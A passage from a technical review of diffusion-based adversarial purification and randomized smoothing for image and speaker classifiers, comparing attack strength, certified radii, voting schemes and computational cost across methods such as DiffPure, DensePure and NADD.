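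- **Too few noise draws.** Attacks commonly averaged 10 to 20 draws, but the gradient kept becoming steadier up to about 64.

The evidence is strongest for guidance. MimicDiffusion depends on the input only through its guidance, and its reported robust accuracies were about 92%. When the missing gradients were restored to the attack, accuracy was 26% to 28% under a majority vote of 128 purified copies, and worst-of-128 robustness was below 5%. Stricter counting cannot explain the drop from 92% to 26–28%, because a majority vote is more lenient than a single run when most runs succeed.

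The case is weaker for DiffPure, which has no guidance. Each demonstration of a gradient error used a single CIFAR-10 image, and Kassis infers that earlier programs "likely" used the software with the timing fault. In a conventional single-run test, the corrected attack left DiffPure at 48.05%. Lee and Kim had already reached 46.84% with approximate gradients, and the strongest attack by Liu and colleagues had reached 48.93%. *DiffBreak* compares its result with 62.11%, a figure that Liu and colleagues obtained with flawed AutoAttack code and later corrected.

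A second comparison, 30.86% against 56.25%, probably mixes two ways of counting. Kassis counts an image as broken if any of 20 final purifications fails, whereas Liu and colleagues used 20 purifications to choose the most damaging candidate. The best-controlled test changed only the gradients and kept a vote over ten purified copies. DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 43.75% with approximate gradients and 39.45% with exact ones, a difference of 11 images out of 256.

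### Worst-of-N and majority-vote results

Kassis attacked DiffPure and GDMP with AutoAttack for up to 100 steps, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Standard accuracy in this table comes from a single run:

| Defence | Copies | Standard accuracy | Worst-of-N | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 89.06% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.80% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
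| DiffPure, ImageNet, convolutional classifier | 8 | 74.22% | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, transformer classifier | 8 | 73.63% | 21.09% | 32.81% |
| GDMP, ImageNet, transformer classifier | 8 | 69.14% | 20.70% | 32.83% |

In the same paper, the selective attack from *DiffHammer*, run with corrected gradients, reached 10.16% for DiffPure, compared with the 17.19% above. Kassis attributes differences of this size to random variation, but this one is 18 images out of 256. Under the majority vote, the two attacks differed by only three images. This fits the earlier arithmetic, since targeting a minority of draws helps an attacker who needs one success but not one who needs most of the votes.

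The worst-of-ten test may also be harsher than ten purifications would be. The attack purifies ten copies at every step and stops at the first success. If that success counts as the final result, as the description implies, an image may have to survive 1,000 purifications. An image that fails twice in a thousand runs would then usually count as broken, although ten real submissions would fool the defence only 2% of the time. Counting a success at any step may partly explain why the score with one copy per step was 35.16%, well below the 48.05% from the conventional test, although those two tests also used different classifiers and numbers of steps.

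Voting over more copies improved accuracy under attack, even though the attacker also averaged over more draws. With 1, 10 and 128 copies, DiffPure's accuracy was 35.16%, 39.45% and 47.72%. GDMP's rose from 8.59% to 32.81% over the same range. Voting also raised DiffPure's standard accuracy, from 89.06% to 92.19%. Even with 128 copies, DiffPure remained well below the 66.56% that Nguyen and colleagues list for an adversarially trained classifier, which needs only one run.

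Perturbations outside the usual size limits cut accuracy to 3.13% or less in all of Kassis's tests, even with voting. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for two standard purifiers under the same kind of attack.

### Whether an attack steers the diffusion model

*DiffBreak* also offers a theorem to explain why purification fails. It states that an attack using gradients through the purifier optimises the whole reverse process, making the diffusion model produce images that the classifier mislabels. The proof writes the probability of a wrong label as an average over all the random paths purification might take. It then shows that averaging the gradients of many runs accurately estimates how this probability changes with the input.

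That result is sound, but it is the standard justification for EOT and holds for any smooth random preprocessing. It shows that the attacker has the right gradient, but not how effective an attack using that gradient will be. A defence would satisfy the theorem and still be robust if every perturbation had a tiny effect.

The attack changes only the input and leaves the network's weights fixed, although Kassis writes as if it adjusted them. The proof also does not show that the attack works on the diffusion model rather than on the classifier, since the gradient passes through both.

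The theorem is meant to overturn the idea that a purifier is safe because it returns natural images. A formula from Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, makes that point more directly. They show that, with an exact score, a stochastic reverse process started from a noisy image v returns a clean image x with a probability density proportional to

p(x) × exp(−‖x − v‖² / (2σ²)),

where p(x) is the density of clean images and σ is the noise level. Natural images close to v are the likeliest results. A perturbation δ moves v, and so changes the relative probability of a wrong-class image x₁ and a right-class image x₀ by the factor exp(δ · (x₁ − x₀)/σ²).

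At DiffPure's CIFAR-10 setting, with pixel values from −1 to 1, σ is 0.34 and a full-size perturbation has a length of 3.5. If x₁ lies 0.1 further than x₀ in the direction of the perturbation, the perturbation raises the odds of x₁ against x₀ about 20-fold. Even a perfect purifier could therefore return a natural image of the wrong class. The attack does not depend on errors in the network, though they may make it easier.

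The paper nevertheless attributes the accuracy that remains after a vote to the noise in the forward and reverse processes. Kassis writes that perturbations that strongly alter individual pixels "are diluted and may not impact most paths". This is a concession from one of the harshest critics of purification, but the experiments do not establish that dilution is the cause.

Secrecy of the noise cannot explain the surviving accuracy as easily as it can for a single run, because an attacker who averages over 128 draws is optimising against nearly the same thing that a 128-copy vote computes. The denoising may instead shrink the perturbation on most draws, or different draws may be vulnerable to such different perturbations that no single perturbation fools most draws. Attacking the whole vote with the noise known would help to separate these two explanations.

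### A vote with a proof

A better attack could still lower any of these scores. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem with a proof that no perturbation below a certain length can change the result of a vote. The defender adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input, classifies the noisy copy, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the original classifier is most likely to give when this noise is added.

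Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the guarantee in its usual form in 2019. As Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, restate it, the label stays the same for every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ].

Here p_A is the probability of the most common label and p_B is the probability of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. If p_A is 0.9, p_B is 0.1 and σ is 0.5, the radius is 0.64.

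The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced these probabilities. A perturbation δ shifts the Gaussian cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖. Of all regions that contain a share p_A of the original cloud, the one whose share drops the most after the shift is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its share becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With two labels, this share falls to one half when ‖δ‖ reaches σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). Any other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well.

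The proof depends only on the noise added to the input. Any random procedure can follow, including a denoiser that injects reverse noise, as long as it never uses the original input again. Reverse noise can therefore change p_A, but it adds nothing to the guarantee itself. DiffPure meets this condition, but ordinary guided purifiers such as GDMP and NADD don't, because they use the input during the reverse process.

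However, DiffPure's noise is too weak for a useful certificate. A perturbation at the Euclidean limit of 0.5 is about four noise standard deviations long. Guaranteeing the label at that distance would require the right answer on more than 99.99% of draws.

The number of draws also limits what a defender can prove. No one knows p_A exactly, so the defender calculates a lower bound from the label counts. At 99.9% confidence, ten unanimous votes show only that p_A is above 0.501, which gives a radius of 0.003σ. A vote of ten purified copies may therefore resist the attacks researchers have tried but provide almost no guarantee. Ten thousand unanimous votes give a radius of 3.2σ, and 100,000 give 3.8σ.

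### One denoising step

Ordinary classifiers do badly on heavily noised images, so the first smoothing methods trained special classifiers to handle them. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead put a trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The proof still holds because the denoiser receives only the noised copy of the image.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the special denoiser with an off-the-shelf diffusion model. For each vote, they added noise to the image, found the diffusion step with the same noise level, ran the network once and classified its estimate of the clean image. They used 100,000 draws per image for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

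Their results are given as certified accuracy, which is the share of test images for which the vote is correct and the proven radius is at least as large as stated. Unlike the score from an attack, this is a lower bound on robust accuracy. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 71.1%, compared with 33.0% for the earlier method with a trained denoiser. On CIFAR-10 it was 63.0%, compared with 41.0%.

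A stronger classifier accounts for part of the gain. With a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, the result there was 55.7%. Training the diffusion model on a wider range of noise levels also helps. In a test with noise at σ = 0.5, an existing classifier labelled 60.1% of images correctly when the denoiser had been trained only at that level, and 72.3% when it had been trained on the full range.

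Carlini and colleagues give two reasons besides speed for running a diffusion model for only one step, even though its images improve over many. At the first step, the network already has all the information about the image that survived the noise, and the fresh noise in later steps can only destroy some of it. A full random run also adds invented but plausible detail, which may belong to another class.

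Suppose that, given the noisy copy, the original was a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3. According to the formula from *DensePure*, a stochastic sampler with an exact score returns a dog in 30% of its runs, and even a perfect classifier would label those images as dogs. A single denoising step instead returns the average of the possible images, which is blurry but the same every time, and a good classifier should usually label it a cat.

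The fresh noise seems to do more harm than the extra steps. Carlini and colleagues also tried EDM's deterministic sampler, which runs the network 35 times without adding noise. At σ = 1.0, using this sampler instead of one-step denoising raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on noised and denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, and a stronger classifier's from 50.8% to 54.0%. It was also more accurate than one-step denoising at the lower noise levels. These are accuracies for single noisy copies, not certified accuracies, but smoothing relies on classifying those copies correctly.

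Blur in the denoised images also causes problems, because classifiers are trained on sharp ones. Hedayatnia and colleagues measured the distance between clean CIFAR-10 images and their denoised versions and found that it grew steadily with the noise. They attribute this to the network's errors in estimating the noise, though even a perfect denoiser would return an average of the possible clean images. They search for noise samples that lead to badly misclassified images, then train the classifier on those images. They report higher certified accuracy than previous methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also builds its classifiers on diffusion-based denoising.

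### Voting over random reverse runs

DensePure keeps the random reverse process and corrects its mistakes with an extra vote. For each noisy copy of the image, it runs a stochastic sampler 40 times, with ten steps per run, and takes the most common of the 40 labels. That label counts as one vote in the smoothing procedure. Certifying one image with 10,000 noisy copies would take four million network evaluations.

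In the cat example, voting over 40 reverse runs raises accuracy from 70% for a single run to 99.4%. If every noisy copy of an image behaved this way, the inner vote would increase the certified radius at σ = 0.5 from 0.26 to about 1.25. For difficult copies, voting lowers accuracy. If only 40% of runs return the right label and the rest agree on a wrong one, the inner vote is right 7% of the time.

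Xiao and colleagues reran the one-step method with the same diffusion model and classifier. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at each Euclidean radius, using the best of three noise levels:

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, as published | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| One step, rerun | 74.0% | 59.8% | 47.0% | 31.0% | 19.0% |
| DensePure | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% |

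DensePure leads at every radius and beats the rerun by about seven points on average. Its gain on CIFAR-10 depends more on the baseline. At a radius of 0.5, DensePure scored 64.6%, 8.4 points above the rerun but only 1.6 above the figure Carlini and colleagues published for the full test set.

In an experiment with 2, 5 and 10 reverse steps, more steps lowered certified accuracy unless the inner vote was used, in which case they raised it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that extra steps improve the images but also add randomness, which can move an image into the wrong class. The vote removes much of that randomness while keeping the improvement in the images. A deterministic sampler would avoid the randomness, so a fair test of reverse noise would compare DensePure with EDM's deterministic sampler under the same certificate.

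The paper also derives the region of inputs for which purification returns the right class, and argues that this region can be larger than earlier methods allowed for. The analysis replaces the random run with the single most probable clean image. The certified figures come from the smoothing theorem, so they do not depend on this analysis.

### Reverse noise that supplies the guarantee

One design does base its proof on the reverse noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) starts the sampler from pure noise that contains no trace of the input. At each reverse step, it moves the predicted clean image a fraction s of the way towards the input and then adds the usual fresh DDPM noise.

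Each step therefore reveals a little about the input, and the fresh noise covers it. If an attacker changes the input by a length r, the average result of step i moves by at most s × cᵢ × r, where cᵢ is the weight of the predicted image in the update. With fresh noise of standard deviation τᵢ, the sampler may keep consulting the input as long as

the sum of (s × cᵢ / τᵢ)² over all guided steps ≤ 1/σ².

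After that, it finishes without the input. This way of adding up what each step reveals comes from differential privacy, which limits how much an output can depend on any one piece of data. The radius formula then holds as if the defender had added forward noise of level σ. Ordinary guided purifiers don't limit the total that their steps reveal.

The measured benefit is modest. Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested 250 ImageNet images and counted those whose correct label they could certify at some radius, however small. At σ = 1.0, one-step denoising certified 62.0% of the images and the new method, with five inner votes, certified 60.4%. At σ = 2.0, one-step denoising certified 26.8% and the new method 32.0%, a difference of 13 images.

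Their tests also confirm that an inner vote can raise certified accuracy while lowering plain accuracy. At σ = 1.5, five votes raised DensePure's certified accuracy from 40.0% to 45.6% but lowered its plain accuracy from 58.0% to 55.2%. Voting makes predictions for easy images more certain, but some difficult images that were occasionally classified correctly become consistently misclassified.

### The reach of the guarantee

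A certificate guarantees that the label, correct or not, will not change within a radius around one input. Each new input needs its own certificate. Strictly, the guarantee applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many draws. A real system takes a finite sample, and the procedure Carlini and colleagues describe gives no answer when the leading label is not far enough ahead.

A single run has no such protection. In the earlier example, with p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, no perturbation of length 0.5 can change the vote, but one can reduce the share of correct runs to 61%. An attacker who gets ten submissions to a system that purifies once would succeed at least once 99% of the time, even though the perturbation is within the certified radius.

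The proof behind the certified vote covers an attacker who knows the whole procedure and the noise distribution, so the vote, unlike single-run purification, does not rely on keeping particular noise values secret. Liu and colleagues also treat smoothing as a different use of randomness from ordinary purification.

The certified radii are small compared with the perturbations used by the attacks in earlier sections. Spread evenly over a 224×224 photograph, a perturbation of length 0.5 changes each value by about a third of one brightness step. The usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows lengths up to 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table above. On CIFAR-10, the 8/255 limit allows lengths up to 1.74, but the largest radius in the published results is 1.0, at which DensePure certifies 37.4% of images.

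## What reverse noise costs in time and accuracy

Drawing reverse noise takes almost no time, since it needs only one random number per pixel value at each step. But it adds time indirectly, because a sampler that injects noise usually has to take many small steps, and every step runs the diffusion network again. Injecting noise also tends to reduce accuracy on clean images somewhat.

### Step counts on CIFAR-10

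Liu and colleagues ran their DDPM and DDIM purifiers with 5 to 100 network evaluations, always from the same level of forward noise. They measured robust accuracy at 8/255 with 20-step PGD and ten noise draws per gradient.

| Network evaluations | DDPM, standard | DDPM, robust | DDIM, standard | DDIM, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.51% | 21.78% | 89.65% | 42.19% |
| 10 | 73.34% | 36.72% | 88.96% | 43.16% |
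| 20 | 81.45% | 45.21% | 87.89% | 41.70% |
| 50 | 85.54% | 46.78% | 88.96% | 42.48% |
| 100 | 85.94% | 47.27% | 88.38% | 42.19% |

The deterministic sampler performs as well with 5 evaluations as with 100. The stochastic sampler becomes more robust than the deterministic one somewhere between 10 and 20 evaluations, but its standard accuracy is always lower.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why skipping steps hurts DDPM: DDPM then injects noise fewer times, so randomness has less influence, and its image quality is sensitive to skipped steps. The second reason is more convincing, because less randomness should have helped standard accuracy, which instead fell by 36 points.

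The size of the injected noise may be much of the problem. Liu and colleagues print the DDPM update with the larger of the two variances that Ho and colleagues considered. The two variances are nearly equal for most steps when the sampler moves one level at a time, but they differ more as steps get longer. With five evaluations, the sampler last injects noise in the step from level 40 to level 20. The larger variance gives this noise a standard deviation of 0.117, although the total at level 20 should be only 0.076. The one remaining evaluation removes roughly the amount of noise expected at level 20, so the classifier probably receives a grainy image. With 100 evaluations, the corresponding figures are 0.011 and 0.010.

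Results with the smaller variance, which always gives the right total amount of noise, support this explanation. Zhang and colleagues, whose general formula gives DDPM the smaller variance, cut DiffPure from 100 reverse steps to 10. Standard accuracy fell from 91.21% to 88.67% and robust accuracy from 54.10% to 50.78%. The same cut lowered the standard accuracy of Liu and colleagues' purifier by 12.6 points and its robust accuracy by 10.6. The two groups used different diffusion models and attacks, so the variance is not the only possible cause of the difference. Even with the right amount of noise, a stochastic sampler needs more steps than a deterministic one, because its step errors shrink more slowly as the steps get shorter.

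### The price of a few points

DDPM with 100 evaluations takes twenty times the computation of DDIM with 5. Its robust accuracy is 5.1 points higher, but its standard accuracy is 3.7 points lower. With 20 evaluations, DDPM takes four times the computation of DDIM and gains 3.0 points of robust accuracy, but its standard accuracy is 8.2 points lower. Under the Euclidean limit of 0.5, DDPM with 100 evaluations gains only 0.7 points of robust accuracy over DDIM, or seven images out of 1,024.

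The five-point gain may be unusually small, however. Liu and colleagues also tested both purifiers with four other CIFAR-10 classifiers, and DDPM led DDIM by 10 to 13 points under the pixel limit. The loss in standard accuracy also varies between datasets. On CIFAR-100, reverse noise raised robust accuracy from 15.23% to 20.41% and lowered standard accuracy from 63.28% to 57.52%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, robust accuracy rose from 4.79% to 11.82% and standard accuracy fell from 60.35% to 57.13%.

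Training can give the same robustness with less computation at run time. After ADDT, which fine-tunes the diffusion model on perturbations, DDIM with 5 evaluations reached 47.27% robust accuracy, matching the original DDPM with 100, and its standard accuracy was 2.6 points higher. The fine-tuning is done once and takes about 12 hours on four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. ADDT also raises DDPM's robust accuracy, to 51.46%, so the highest score still requires the extra steps.

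Reverse noise does not always require more steps. Liu and colleagues compared two EDM purifiers, one with churn and one without. Both ran the network 50 times, but the one with churn had somewhat lower standard accuracy. The corrector usually needs one more network evaluation per step, which would take DiffPure from 100 evaluations to about 200.

### Run times on ImageNet

Nguyen and colleagues timed four purifiers on 256×256 ImageNet images using one H100 graphics processor. The last column shows each purifier's time divided by its number of steps.

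| Purifier | Cycles | Steps | Seconds per image | Milliseconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 1 | 100 | 4.13 | 41 |
| Lee and Kim, single cycle | 1 | 200 | 15.88 | 79 |
| Lee and Kim, full schedule | 8 | 620 | 46.98 | 76 |
| NADD | 1 | 29 | 1.08 | 37 |

NADD is reported to be 47 times faster than the best earlier method, but the times of 46.98 and 1.08 seconds give a ratio of about 43. The higher figure probably comes from rounding NADD's time to one second. Fewer steps account for a factor of 21, mostly because NADD runs one cycle where Lee and Kim run eight, and faster steps account for the remaining factor of two. NADD is 3.8 times as fast as DiffPure, again almost entirely because it takes fewer steps.

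This speed comes from EDM's short schedule, which would run just as fast without reverse noise. In NADD, standard accuracy fell as reverse noise increased, while robust accuracy under the pixel limit rose.

A second set of timings in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the first. It lists NADD's ImageNet time as 1.2 seconds at a "diffusion time step" of 10, 5.8 seconds at 50 and 24.7 seconds at 200. If these are step counts, 29 steps should take about 3.5 seconds. A slower machine could explain the difference. Training the diffusion model also takes time, though only once. Nguyen and colleagues trained their ImageNet model for 917,000 iterations on 64 H100s.

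DiffAP's claimed tenfold acceleration refers to the number of denoising steps, 10 instead of 100. Zhang and colleagues found that DiffPure can also run with ten steps, with a loss of about three points. Other guided purifiers lose far more. With ten steps, GDMP's standard accuracy dropped to 13.47% and MimicDiffusion's to 11.91%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the guidance in those methods needs retuning for each number of steps. DiffAP's guidance still works with ten steps because it blends the input directly into the predicted image, so here too the speed has little to do with reverse noise.

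### One-step purifiers

Consistency models go further and replace the whole reverse process with one network evaluation, or a few. Such a model is a function f that takes any point on a noise-free path straight to the clean end of that path, so two points on the same path must give the same result:

f(x at level t, t) = f(x′ at level t′, t′).

To train a consistency model f by distillation, developers use an existing diffusion model to take a single noise-free step from a noisy image to a slightly cleaner one. They then adjust f until its outputs for the two images agree. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024), which builds a purifier on this idea, states that generating an image takes two to four network evaluations.

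*DBLP* (2025) adapts the distillation to attacked images. It reports 0.2 seconds per image and describes its robust accuracy as state of the art. That is less than a fifth of NADD's time on ImageNet, but the two times are comparable only if the hardware and image size were the same. High robust accuracy is also weak evidence of a good defence unless the attack was strong, as DiffAP's results show.

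Designers of fast purifiers disagree about whether randomness is desirable. *LightPure* (2024), a purifier for mobile devices, notes that researchers often blame a lack of randomness for the weakness of purifiers built on older generative models. *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024) counts determinism as an advantage, because each starting point then yields exactly one image. Its method optimises the starting point repeatedly, so the one-step generator still runs many times per image.

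A sampler that runs the model only once has no intermediate steps at which to add reverse noise. For one-dimensional Gaussian data with s = t = 1, a perfect consistency model leaves 0.71 of an offset, the same fraction as the noise-free path it reproduces. An ordinary denoiser run once leaves 0.50, but its output varies less than the data.

Running the model more than once can bring noise back, because the usual multi-step procedure adds fresh noise to the output and applies f again. Each round at noise level 1 multiplies the offset by 0.71 and, unlike DiffAP's random sampling, keeps the correct variance. Four evaluations would therefore leave 0.25 of the offset, as much as the stochastic equation leaves with triple noise and many small steps. By this estimate, consistency models could add reverse noise with little computation, although each round removes genuine detail along with the perturbation.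 Nguyen and colleagues propose combining NADD with a consistency model but did not test the combination.

Short purifiers are also easier to test, because computing the exact gradient through one to four network evaluations takes little memory. Attacks on them therefore don't need to approximate the gradient.

### Noise without denoising

If added noise protected a classifier by itself, a defender could skip the reverse process and save nearly all of the defence's computing time. Bai and colleagues made this case for speaker verification in July 2026. They used AudioPure, a diffusion purifier for sound, to protect a system that decides whether two recordings come from the same person. They compared AudioPure with a version that only adds its forward noise.

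The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. Without a defence, it was 1.25% on genuine recordings and 69.35% after a 50-step gradient attack. The last column gives processing time as a fraction of the recording's length.

| Forward steps | Defence | Genuine recordings | Attacked recordings | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
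| 1 | Noise and denoising | 2.90% | 3.85% | 0.078 |
| 1 | Noise only | 2.80% | 4.05% | 0.007 |
| 3 | Noise and denoising | 6.40% | 7.00% | 0.212 |
| 3 | Noise only | 5.70% | 5.95% | 0.007 |

On these figures, denoising takes at least eleven times as long and brings no benefit against an attacker who ignores the defence. However, when Bai and colleagues computed the attack's gradients through the defence, the error rate was 10.40% with AudioPure and 41.60% with plain Gaussian noise.

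That gap is weaker evidence for denoising than it looks, because the attack on AudioPure may have been weak. The two defences left recordings of almost identical quality, with measured signal-to-distortion ratios of 12.49 and 12.42 decibels, so AudioPure's single denoising step seems to remove very little. Perturbations that defeat plain noise should then defeat AudioPure too, and running those perturbations against AudioPure would settle the matter. Either result would reveal little about reverse noise, because a DDPM sampler adds none in its final step, and AudioPure took only one step here.

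The two-step version of Bai and colleagues' own method, which learns what noise to add, had an error rate of 9.35% under the attack through the defence. It took 0.014 times the recording's length to run, compared with 0.050 for AudioPure on the same hardware. Adding SSNI, which chooses the noise level for each input, raised AudioPure's time to 1.085 times the recording's length.

### Votes and changing answers

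A majority vote multiplies the computation by the number of purified copies. At the H100 speeds above, eight DiffPure runs on one ImageNet image, run one after another, would take 33 seconds, and ten NADD runs would take 11. Running the copies in parallel is faster, but memory limits how many can run at once. Kassis used eight copies on ImageNet and describes such numbers as the most that fit on a modern graphics processor.

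In return, the vote restores some of the standard accuracy that random purification loses. Voting over eight copies raised DiffPure's accuracy from 74.22% to 77.02% with one ImageNet classifier and from 73.63% to 77.34% with another. It raised GDMP's from 69.14% to 75.00%.

Purifying each input only once takes less computation than repeating the process, but the answers change from run to run. Intermittent errors are hard to reproduce, which complicates debugging and audits. A fixed random seed would make the answers repeatable, but an attacker who learned the seed could craft perturbations against the known noise.

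### The expense of testing

The most demanding ImageNet test by Liu and colleagues took about seven days on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards. It used 1,024 images, with 200 PGD steps per image and 20 noise draws per step. Each image required 4,000 gradients through the purifier and almost 80 minutes of GPU time.

Tests that use less compute overstate the defence's robustness. The same purifier kept 46.92% accuracy against an attack with 20 steps and ten draws, which used a twentieth as many gradients as the full attack. The full attack lowered accuracy by almost 12 points, to 35.31%. On CIFAR-10, the shorter attack took about five hours on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, and AutoAttack took nearly 25 hours.

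*Keep It Real* (2025) compared purifiers based on image compression with a diffusion purifier, which it tested on only a small part of ImageNet because of the computation required. A first attack at 8/255 found no useful gradients and left accuracy at 69%. A second attack, with 100 PGD steps, succeeded but took two days on two A100 processors. Because the purifier is random, accuracy kept fluctuating late in the attack, averaging 28.1% over the last 50 steps and dipping to 21.9%. The accuracy reported for this run could therefore differ by about six points, depending on whether testers used the average or the minimum.

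The computing time also burdens attackers, but less than it burdens testers. A tester needs hundreds of images for a stable percentage. At an accuracy near 45%, the standard error is about three percentage points with 256 images and 1.6 with 1,024. An attacker may need only one image, and 80 minutes on a consumer graphics card is little time to spend on a valuable target.

### The methods side by side

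Two rows of the table below are comparable only if the dataset, classifier and attack all match. Only the rows marked "PGD 20 × 10" (20 attack steps with ten noise draws per gradient) come from a single set of tests, which Liu and colleagues ran. NADD was tested against a stronger attack on CIFAR-10. DiffAP was tested against an attack that approximated the purifier with five large steps, and its score is probably far too high. The ten-copy vote result comes from Kassis, who used a larger classifier.

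The CIFAR-10 rows use a perturbation limit of 8/255 and the ImageNet rows use 4/255. A dash in the time column means there is no timing on the same H100. The table counts steps for NADD, whose solver may run the network twice per step.

| Method | Reverse noise | Network evaluations | Seconds per image | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | |
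| DDIM purifier | None | 5 | – | 89.65% | 42.19% | PGD 20 × 10 |
| DDPM purifier | DDPM | 100 | – | 85.94% | 47.27% | PGD 20 × 10 |
| DiffPure | DDPM | 100 | – | 89.26% | 55.96% | PGD 20 × 10 |
| DiffPure with corrector | DDPM and corrector | About 200 | – | 85.25% | 59.77% | PGD 20 × 10 |
| EDM purifier | None | 50 | – | 87.99% | 60.45% | PGD 20 × 10 |
| EDM purifier | Churn, setting 6 | 50 | – | 86.43% | 62.50% | PGD 20 × 10 |
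| NADD | Churn, setting 2 | Up to 38 steps | – | 90.22% | 59.52% | PGD 200 × 20 |
| DiffAP | All noise replaced | 10 | – | 95.90% | 83.98% | PGD 200 × 5, approximate |
| DiffPure, vote of ten | DDPM | 1,000 | – | 91.02% | 39.45% | AutoAttack, ten draws |
| **ImageNet** | | | | | | |
| DiffPure | DDPM | 100 | 4.13 | 71.48% | 38.71% | PGD, 20 steps |
| Lee and Kim, eight cycles | Fresh noise in every cycle | 620 | 46.98 | 70.74% | 42.15% | PGD, 20 steps |
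| NADD | Churn, setting 2 | 29 steps | 1.08 | 76.23% | 44.23% | AutoAttack, possibly PGD |
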